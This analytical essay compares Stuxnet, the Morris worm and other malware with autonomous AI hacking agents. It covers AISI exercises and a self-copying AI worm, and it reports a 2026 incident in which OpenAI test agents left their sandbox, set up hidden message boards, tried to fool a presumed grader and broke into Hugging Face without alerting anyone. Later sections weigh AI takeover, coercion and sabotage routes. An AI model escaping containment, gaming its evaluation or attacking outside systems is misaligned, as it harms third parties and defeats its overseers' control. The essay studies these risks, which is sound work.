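Industroyer's relay tool could not detect or correct the address error that made it fail in 2016. An agent might have noticed that the relays were not responding, looked up the correct format and tried again. In Zero Energy, the Astra models tested hypotheses about the network and repaired their own tools, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security.

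The value of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The worm that Guan and colleagues tested succeeded in 36% of its attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 89% of the time. The real benefit of retrying was smaller, because the most difficult machines accounted for many of the failures.

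An agent attacking machinery may not get five attempts, because learning by trial and error could give it away as quickly as Triton gave itself away when it set off a shutdown at the Saudi plant. AISI acknowledges that its earlier exercises had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so they did not reproduce this risk. An agent might do better by watching a plant's sensors and adjusting its commands gradually, though it would still depend on the sensors measuring what it needed to know. Stuxnet could make such adjustments only in ways its developers had planned.

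The difference in goals mainly affects how well people can control the software. A worm only follows its instructions, though it can still surprise its author, as the Morris worm did. An agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself, and may choose some that nobody wanted. Guan and colleagues did not tell their worm to improve its own code, but it sometimes rewrote the code after an attack or a copying attempt failed. They therefore ran the containment system outside the machines the worm could alter. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its hacking tests.

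A built-in check confined Stuxnet's damage to its target. Such a check would be less reliable in a program that can rewrite itself. Companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests, which can make an agent less useful to an attacker than ordinary malware. However, Guan and colleagues point out that people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware can get around its refusals. Refusals therefore help most when a company keeps the model on its own servers.

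### Two arguments that AI removes the old limits

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that agents a government builds to plan and carry out cyberattacks without supervision could cause a catastrophe if people lost control of them, even without being superintelligent.

Dubber and Lazar start by comparing software agents with physical weapons. A drone that stops obeying orders soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, so the damage resembles an industrial accident. A software agent has no such limit and can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar then divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's aim, and find existing AI tools that could handle each of the first six with little or no human help. They consider existing tools weakest at the last stage, but think the main remaining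 task is to combine the tools into one reliable system.

Finally, Dubber and Lazar explain why states would build autonomous agents. Governments want to be able to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water. A smaller state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. They expect these pressures to push states into using agents before testing them fully.

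In past incidents, the people who released the most widespread worms had little interest in machinery, and those who attacked machinery mostly chose their targets carefully. A military AI agent might be able to spread and also target the power grid.

The comparison with drones is weaker. Software needs no fuel, but an AI agent needs chips and electricity, and must keep finding more of both to spread. Any physical harm would happen in the last of the seven stages. Dubber and Lazar illustrate this stage with an agent that wipes an electoral commission's servers and backups eight days before a vote, which would be serious but would not damage any machinery. The Cooling Tower result suggests that AI has improved at this stage since they wrote, at least in simulations.

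Bahrami and colleagues argue more broadly that cyberattacks have achieved so little in war because human operators are limited. They attribute Maschmeyer's trilemma to these limits and add that operators need time to prepare again after an attack. If AI does this work, they argue, an attacker could strike many targets at once and keep striking.

They propose comparing the speed of an attack with the speed of the victim's recovery. Damage that engineers can reverse within hours could become permanent in practice if the attacker caused more of it faster than they could repair it. Applied to a power grid, suppose that an attacker disconnects *a* substations an hour and that crews reconnect *r*. If *a* is greater than *r*, the number without power after *t* hours is

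(a − r) × t

If attackers disabled 15 substations an hour and repair crews restored ten, 120 would be without power after a day. The crews could keep up if attackers disabled only eight an hour. AI could therefore cause a much worse blackout by disabling substations faster, even if each attack were no more destructive.

But this assumes that the attacker can keep disconnecting substations after crews have reconnected them. Once crews switch to manual control, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, they can reconnect each substation for good, and the blackout ends however fast the attacker works. The argument is stronger for equipment that people can't run without computers, and for attacks that hit more sites than the available crews can visit.

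Zero Energy partly supports Bahrami and colleagues on labour. At $168 a run, attacking 300 similar networks would cost about $50,000, which would greatly ease GovAI's concern about an attacker's capacity to work on many targets at once. The estimate covers only the cost of running the model and assumes that real networks are no harder to attack than the simulated one. The paper's two lead authors also have a professional interest in the subject, since one works at Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, and the other runs AI security research at Cisco.

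### Defenders, site knowledge and size

Defenders can use the same models. AISI had AI agents attack a copy of its own cloud systems and found configuration mistakes that it could then correct. It also found that a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one correctly flagged some of it as suspicious.

Defenders have the advantage that they can search their own networks before an attacker arrives, but they have to act on what they find. Haigh advises organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days. That may be difficult for a factory or power station, where installing a repair can mean stopping the equipment. Some of the most useful repairs don't require AI, such as changing default passwords like those at the Polish wind and solar farms.

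Good defences still seem to work against the newest models, at least some of the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly any better at avoiding detection (52% compared with 51%).

Avoiding detection matters more as the number of targets grows. If an attacker has a 99% chance of going unnoticed at each of 300 sites, and the chances are independent, its chance of going unnoticed at all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Cheap labour does not change this calculation. Whether one discovery would ruin the whole operation depends on how quickly the first victim to notice warned the others and whether they could act in time.

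A second reply is that an attack on machinery still requires knowledge of the particular site. An AI agent inside a company's network could reduce this problem by reading manuals, diagrams and control settings much faster than a person could. But the documents may be out of date or may not describe how equipment behaves when misused. Stuxnet's developers seem to have rehearsed on real centrifuges. An AI acting through software alone would have to find an accurate simulation, or experiment on the target and risk discovery.

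How much testing an attacker needs depends on the aim. Someone who only wanted to open breakers, or who did not mind if half of the attempts failed, would need to know much less than Stuxnet's developers did. The need for testing therefore protects better against precise physical attacks than against crude ones, and better against severe equipment damage than against service interruptions.

The third reply is that an AI model is much larger than a typical worm. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. A 40-gigabyte model, small enough for a single high-end GPU, would be about 100 million times larger. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take nearly an hour. That would not much delay a worm that spreads over several days, but administrators could notice the unusually large transfer, and then a GPU that is busy for no obvious reason. Copies on ordinary machines do not need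 their own model if they can reach one elsewhere. Guan and colleagues suggest that a future worm could also use stolen accounts with AI companies, but the companies could close those accounts.

Model size is also why the most impressive results come from different systems. The worm that could run its own model spread across an undefended network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended one, but AISI did not test whether it could copy itself onto other computers, and OpenAI does not offer it for download. Mythos Preview completed the industrial exercise, and Anthropic does not offer it for download either. The dangerous abilities are split between programs, as they were with Stuxnet and NotPetya, but here they depend on the same general skills and could appear in one program as smaller models improve.

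Haigh expects freely downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because AISI has found that downloadable models are four to six months behind the leading ones. In 2025, AISI put the lag at six to ten months. It cautioned that its more recent comparison did not show whether downloadable models would repeat the latest jumps in ability. Even if Haigh is right, such a model may need many GPUs to run, and most office networks that a worm could infect do not have them.

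## AI agents that left their tests in 2026, compared with the Morris worm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. The incident is therefore more direct evidence than any exercise on a simulated network for the fifth premise, that an AI could do harm without human help. Several experts responded to the incident by comparing the agents with the Morris worm.

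### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write exploits. In each task, an agent gets a program with a flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to have no connection to the internet or to one another. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so the test would measure the models' full abilities.

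The two most detailed accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

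Beginning on 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. The next day, some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Agents also got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the same service.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own commands there, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one system to having administrator access to several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.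 The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to concern hacking tests, according to security expert Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The attack shrank before OpenAI knew about it. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that their own agents had saved. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

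### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Although OpenAI used no such grader, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how it worked.

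OpenAI describes the motive as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the grader was a stronger motive than stealing answers, which better explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept going.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. This weakens their evidence, because they found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

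### Other agents that went too far

*When AI goes rogue* (The Star, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its systems after the attack and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic attributes these incidents to failures of both security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Anthropic also planned to let METR study the incidents independently.

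AISI found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the public internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% (Nextgov, *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm*, 2026). In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a free software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

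Researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had been using another message board, on an obscure German wiki, since May. It held roughly 18,000 messages, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. There have therefore probably been more incidents than the known ones.

### How close the comparison is

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face attack the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm. He meant its effect on how people would think about their infrastructure, which does not require the two incidents to be otherwise similar. Schneier asked how the attack differed from the worm, which he described as another experiment that escaped the lab. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared the two at length in an August essay.

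| | Morris worm, 1988 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Morris released it, probably on purpose, but underestimated its effects | OpenAI ran the test on purpose but did not mean the agents to leave it |
| Growth in numbers | The worm copied itself | OpenAI started every agent |
| Speed | Reached sites across the United States in one night | Took under three days to run commands at one company |
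| What ended it | Repairs by programmers at many sites, mostly within two days | An unexplained shutdown of many agents, then Hugging Face's lockout |
| Time until the public knew the source | About three days | Ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face |
| Physical harm | None | None known |

Intent is harder to judge for the agents than for the people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical. The Center for AI Safety reports that some declined to take part and none alerted a human. SE Gyges remarked that the AI systems in the 2026 break-ins had orders to hack but hit the wrong targets. That description fits this case poorly because the agents, though ordered to hack, did not mistake Hugging Face for their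 assigned target.

Schneier also asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used against Morris. One reason may be that OpenAI's staff do not seem to have meant their agents to enter Hugging Face. In Morris's case, the appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter computers without permission, though not that he meant to cause damage.

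The difference in how the numbers grew matters more for the second premise, about code escaping its author's control. More agents joined the attack partly because OpenAI launched new groups on 10 and 11 July. The agents shared information with each other, such as login details and attack code. They also installed a small program at Hugging Face that fetched and carried out their commands. The models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the incident is not evidence that a model can copy itself out of a company.

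OpenAI could have ended the attack by shutting down the test, but it did not know it needed to. Morris could do nothing about the copies of his worm on other people's machines.

Fixing flaws worked less well than it had in 1988. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents in an earlier round of tests had taken over the service that supplied their software. The company took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests with a fresh copy. Within two days, the new agents had built another message board and found another flaw. The Morris worm could not find new flaws, because it had only the methods its author had given it.

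On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left behind by the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access to the service. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

The Morris worm spread much faster, but the agents had a harder task because they had to find new flaws during the attack, while Morris had prepared his methods in advance. Hugging Face was also only one company, so the attack is weak evidence of how quickly agents could break into thousands.

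On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI named its models as the source of the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The essay is wrong to say that the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk, but it has a point that victims shouldn't depend on the responsible company coming forward. Hugging Face had a clue, the name of an OpenAI server in its records, but hadn't publicly identified the source.

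The attack had no known physical effect, so it adds no evidence for the first premise. That summer's reports of physical disruption were about human hackers. According to the Center for AI Safety, Iranian hackers broke into a British power plant in July and caused a four-day shutdown. The center says the hackers are suspected of using AI. If they did, the AI was helping people pursue their own aims, which is not what the fifth premise describes.

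### How CERT was founded

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) draws its main lesson from what happened after the Morris worm. The programmers who fought the worm mostly did not know one another, and their success depended on who happened to have whose phone number. Five days after the release, participants at a National Computer Security Center meeting to review the response concluded that somebody needed to be in charge, which led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

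Later testimony claimed that CERT was running within 72 hours, but the official announcement came five weeks after the worm. The first team had four part-time workers, some with no background in security. Georgia Killcrece, an early member, started as an administrative assistant answering calls about incidents and later became an important trainer in the field.

A working international network of response teams took much longer to build. The essay cites a study by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke of responses to computer incidents from 1989 to 2005, which found that the main difficulty was trust. An organisation that reports a break-in reveals its own weaknesses, so it needs to trust whoever receives the report. Personal friendships had provided enough trust when the internet was small and academic, but not once it became commercial. Over about 15 years, engineers wrote common standards and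 a handbook for new teams, while teams in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region set up their own accreditation and drills. When the Melissa email worm struck in 1999, much of the world still had no response team.

The essay concludes that governments and companies should start building similar networks now for incidents involving AI agents, because they will not have another two decades to do it. The history may be even less encouraging, since lone hackers released most of the large email worms between 1998 and 2005, before or just as the earlier network was taking shape. CERT may have reduced the harm from those outbreaks, but the warning of 1988 did not prevent them.

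### Whether to welcome small failures

The essay takes the term "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management. Perrow thought society might therefore redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that accidents may cost less than a redesign and that people learn from them. It says society should expect and "even welcome" incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and it warns against banning whole categories of experiments.

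This argument assumes that later failures will also be small, or that people will be ready before a large one happens, but nobody can choose how large the next failure will be. The damage at Hugging Face was limited partly because the agents were looking for information about a test. Agents with the same access and a different goal might have deleted the company's data.

A series of cheap accidents can also make the average cost look lower than it is. Suppose nine accidents in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya. Most of them would look like inexpensive lessons, but the average would be about $1 billion.

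Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists still didn't know how to prevent one. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal judgement about the future, which the attack cannot confirm. The essay partly supports this concern by predicting that people will build groups of agents for deliberate attacks, which will be much more dangerous.

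OpenAI's experience is evidence that people don't automatically learn from small failures. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided not to stop it. Even after the agents' takeover of the software service came to light on 5 July, security leaders did not realise how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

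The public accident had more effect. OpenAI removed the software service from its research environment, and Anthropic found in a review that its own models had broken into three outside organisations. This supports the essay's case for learning from accidents, but people can learn from an accident without welcoming it. It also suggests that failures are more useful when outsiders hear about them.

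METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to examine how the agents reasoned and whether their training had encouraged the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Less than two months after the attack became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing more advanced models.

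## The difference between breaking systems and controlling them

For about two days in July 2026, OpenAI's agents controlled some of Hugging Face's servers, but this gave them no power over people. Many warnings about advanced AI are about power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the usual reason, which is that AI systems much more intelligent than people might have harmful objectives that power over humans would plausibly help them achieve. An argument that starts with Stuxnet and ends with an AI in charge therefore also has to show how an AI could go from breaking things to controlling them.

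### Sabotage, coercion and lasting control

Sabotage means making a system fail or work badly. Coercion by threat of sabotage means getting people to do something by threatening to make a system fail, or to stop it from recovering. Lasting control means being able to make a system do useful things repeatedly, even after its owners have noticed and objected. Someone who can sabotage a system can't necessarily operate it, and taking it over briefly doesn't amount to lasting control.

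| Incident | Sabotage | Coercion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Yes | No known demand | Secret control of some equipment, but Iran still ran the plant |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Yes | No known demand | Of circuit breakers, for hours at most |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes, of data | Yes: ransom demands, which raised little money | None of any use |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes, of data | Only in appearance | None of any use |
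| Triton, 2017 | Unclear whether the hackers intended it | No known demand | Of safety controllers, until these shut the plant down |
| Caracas, 2026 | Possibly | Part of a military operation | Possibly of the power supply, for a short time |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No | No | Of several groups of servers, for about two days |

The Morris worm fits none of the columns, since its author probably didn't mean to disable anything and could not direct the copies.

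None of these incidents gave the attackers lasting control. Hackers have often kept secret access to a network for months, but they tend to lose it soon after they use it to break something, as happened in Ukraine in 2015, because sabotage usually reveals the intrusion. Stuxnet lasted longer partly because the damage looked like ordinary wear.

### A request for takeover routes

Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, started a LessWrong thread called *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. She had posted it by 19 June 2014, the date of the follow-up post *An AI Takeover Thought Experiment*. Grace asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer could come to control substantial physical resources, preferably using technology that ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years. Readers tried to work out how the AI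 could get from access to control.

*Project guide*, by Grace and Muehlhauser, gives two reasons for collecting such ideas. Knowing the routes could help people block them, and people might take the risk more seriously if they could picture it. A colleague at MIRI replied that Grace did not speak for the whole institute, and that vivid but unlikely stories make people think they understand the problem better than they do.

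One commenter thought the AI's most likely route was to take over computers one after another. It would start with a published security flaw and search each captured machine for passwords and other ways into more machines. Eventually it would reach a programmer's computer at a large software company and send out an update that gave it control of every machine that installed it. The AI would then use these computers to think, suppress news of its existence and operate factory robots.

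Parts of this story have since happened separately. NotPetya's creators spread it through a Ukrainian accounting program, and OpenAI's agents shared login details that one of them had found online. In a test, the worm built by Guan and colleagues could often run its own model on captured machines that had a suitable chip. But no program is known to have taken over factory robots and put them to work for itself.

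Another reader cited a 2002 estimate that a small worm with a prepared list of addresses could infect almost all vulnerable servers in under thirty seconds. A third replied that what matters for taking over the world is "the amount and nature of control" that an exploit provides. Stuxnet had reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, but nobody could have used it to make Iran's nuclear programme build bombs and rockets and launch them. (The inspectors' counts suggest about a ninth.)

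This objection is right about Stuxnet. A saboteur needs to find only one way for a machine to fail, while building a bomb requires many people and machines to do the right things in the right order for years. But Stuxnet was made to break centrifuges, so we can't infer much from it about a program designed to control machines. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid did operate its breakers, though only briefly.

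### Threats without control

A commenter in the thread replied that destruction can itself bring control, quoting *Dune*: "He who can destroy a thing, controls a thing." The commenter's example was an AI that hides deadly germs around the world and blackmails humanity. 80,000 Hours similarly describes the ability to threaten destruction as the most dangerous of the seven routes to power it lists. Whether malware could support a comparable threat depends on how much harm it could do and whether the victims believed the threat.

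Suppose that an attacker threatens damage *D* unless a government makes a concession that would cost it *C*. The government thinks the damage will happen with probability *p* if it refuses, and with probability *q* even if it gives in. Comparing only the expected costs, it should give in if

C < (p − q) × D

If the threat is another NotPetya, with *D* at $10 billion, *p* at 30% and *q* at 10%, the government should concede no more than $2 billion. That is a lot of money for a criminal, but far less than running a country is worth. A threat to kill most of the population could justify much larger concessions, so the commenter's example works better with germs than with malware.

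An attacker can make the threat more believable by demonstrating it, but a demonstration also helps defenders find and repair the flaw. This would be less of a problem for an AI that could keep finding new flaws, as OpenAI's agents did after the company blocked their first routes. But it would have trouble lowering *q*. People would have little reason to trust it to keep a bargain, especially if it demanded more computers, which would make its next threat stronger.

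There is little evidence that cyberattacks can coerce a government. Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and the blackouts did not make Ukraine submit to Russia. Sceptics of cyber war would expect this, since a government has little reason to yield to damage that engineers can quickly repair. But these cases are weak evidence about whether threats would work, because neither attack came with a known public demand. Criminals do better with ransomware because they demand money from individual victims, many of whom can afford to pay.

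### Starting with computers and money

An AI would not need to control a country at the start. 80,000 Hours argues that getting a large amount of money by hacking would already give it a form of power over people. Its example is the theft of $624 million from Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency service, which went unnoticed for six days. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how an AI that someone has released could steal money as North Korea does, copy itself to scattered data centres and blackmail its opponents.

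Money can hire people, so this reply makes the lack of robots a smaller obstacle, but a large gap remains between stealing money and controlling the world. A sceptic in the LessWrong thread proposed counting an AI as having taken over the world if it captured a quarter of the world's annual output, which was then about $85 trillion in total. A quarter is about $21 trillion a year, or about 34,000 thefts the size of the one at Ronin Network. Money can buy influence out of proportion to its amount, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty. But North Korea doesn't control other countries, even though it has stolen billions and has an army and nuclear weapons.

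The sceptic also doubted that captured computers would help much, because an AI might need a supercomputer, and many ordinary machines joined by slow connections are a poor substitute for one. By 2026 this objection was weaker, because the model in Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a single high-end chip. Another commenter noted that discoveries of networks of a million hijacked computers had become routine. Those networks are probably the closest malware has come to lasting control, but their operators mostly control ordinary computers.

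An AI trying to take control would face other people with similar technology. One commenter parodied AI takeover stories by imagining an AI in 1920 that does arithmetic over the phone better than any human, handles the accounts of every big company and ends up ruling the world. In reality, calculating machines spread widely and no single owner took over. This suggests that to take control, an AI would need a large lead over its rivals or would have to hide its abilities.

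*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is difficult, an AI might still gain more by attempting it than by cooperating, but a failed early attempt could lead people to discover the AI and shut it down. The incidents give no reason to think takeover would be easy for a much more capable AI, though they do not settle how difficult it would be.

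### An AI's need for electricity

A catastrophe does not require a takeover. If software caused a weeks-long blackout across a continent, many people could die even if the program gained nothing and stopped working the next day. The Stuxnet objection therefore does not rebut the claim that an autonomous AI could cause large-scale physical harm, because such harm requires only sabotage. That claim depends on whether one program could break or interrupt enough systems at once, and no known malware has caused a disaster close to that size.

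An AI that wanted to keep its power would have a reason to avoid such a disaster because, as a commenter in the thread pointed out, it would need electricity and replacement hardware. A data centre with backup generators could survive a short blackout, but in a long one somebody would have to keep delivering fuel. Over the following years, somebody would also have to make and install new chips. Another commenter thought an AI might even try to prevent wars and power failures to protect its computers. *An AI Takeover Thought Experiment* also starts from what an escaped AI would need to survive. It suggests that people who expect the AI to begin by building a small physical foothold may be thinking too much like humans.

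This dependence also makes some threats less believable. People who know that an AI would stop working without the grid have less reason to believe that it would destroy the grid if they refused its demands.

An AI could try to black out one country while running on computers in another. This would take more precision than NotPetya's creators managed, since their worm spread to Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that an AI could instead hack humanoid robots, use them to attack people with biological weapons and gradually rebuild the infrastructure for itself. Rebuilding it would require robots that can maintain power stations and make chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe today's humanoid robots as rudimentary.

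An AI's need for electricity won't stop it from attacking a power grid if it does not plan for its own survival. A government might order an AI agent to attack an enemy's grid, or an agent might cause a blackout by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but it shows that people will sometimes give an AI destruction as a goal.

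People depend on electricity and computers too. One commenter in the thread suggested that governments might stop an escaped AI by destroying all computers with an electromagnetic pulse. Another replied that such a pulse over the United States would kill 80% of the population through starvation. The second commenter gave no source for the figure, but food and water supplies do depend on electricity. People could therefore become unable in practice to switch off an AI, even if they still had the technical means to do it.

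Several writers think an AI could gain lasting control without breaking anything, by making people depend on it. A commenter in the thread suggested building "a world system that depends on the AI for functioning". The takeover story in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* relies on the same kind of dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing decisions to AI one after another to keep up with rivals that use it. In their account, this could happen through many sensible choices, without any AI seizing power. NotPetya shows how much a company like Maersk depended on its computers, but it is not evidence that people would let computers make their decisions.

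### Sabotage as a way to stop AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, cites Stuxnet twice to support different conclusions. It first describes Stuxnet as an attack that only states or highly skilled specialists could carry out at the time, and warns that AI could give terrorists similar abilities. It later compares Stuxnet with what a government might do to stop a rival country's AI project.

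The second idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A government that tried to dominate the world with AI, or risked losing control of one, could expect other governments to disable its project. In one example of how such a conflict might escalate, governments begin by spying, then secretly sabotage the training process. They could then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Governments would be using the threat of sabotage to coerce an AI project, exploiting the AI's need for electricity and cooling.

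Stuxnet supports part of this plan. It shows that a government can secretly damage a well-guarded project in another country, and the damage caused some delay. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope mainly for delay. They expect the standoff to postpone AI that far surpasses humans rather than prevent it for good.

But Stuxnet depended on secrecy, while a threat can deter only if the other side knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government's readiness to sabotage rivals' AI projects to be common knowledge. They also note that training an AI is unpredictable enough for sabotage to look like an ordinary failure. A government that blamed its own engineers would have no reason to back down, so secret attacks would delay its project without deterring it. Open attacks would make the threat clearer but also make retaliation more likely.

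The attack on Natanz also took a long time to prepare, with about four years between the registration of Stuxnet's first internet addresses and the heavy losses of centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI research done by AIs could fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, four years of preparation would correspond to 40 years of progress, so governments would have to get ready long before the dangerous stage began. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend developing cyberattacks on AI projects in advance. Data centres may be easier targets than Natanz, since many of them use similar equipment.

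Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The 2020 explosion at Natanz gives some reason to doubt this, because it did far more damage than Stuxnet. They also advise governments to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would put fewer people at risk.
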